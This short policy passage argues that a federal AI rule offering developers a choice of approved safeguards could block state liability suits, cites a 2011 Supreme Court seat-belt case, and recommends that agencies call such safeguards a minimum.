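A federal AI rule that let developers choose among approved safeguards might have the same effect. If victims couldn't sue a developer for choosing the weakest one, the developer's insurer would have no reason to ask for a better one. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed a similar suit over a missing shoulder belt, because giving carmakers a choice hadn't been an important aim of the federal seat belt rule. An agency that wants to preserve state liability claims should therefore say in its rule that the approved safeguards are a minimum, and that a developer may still be liable if it should have done more.
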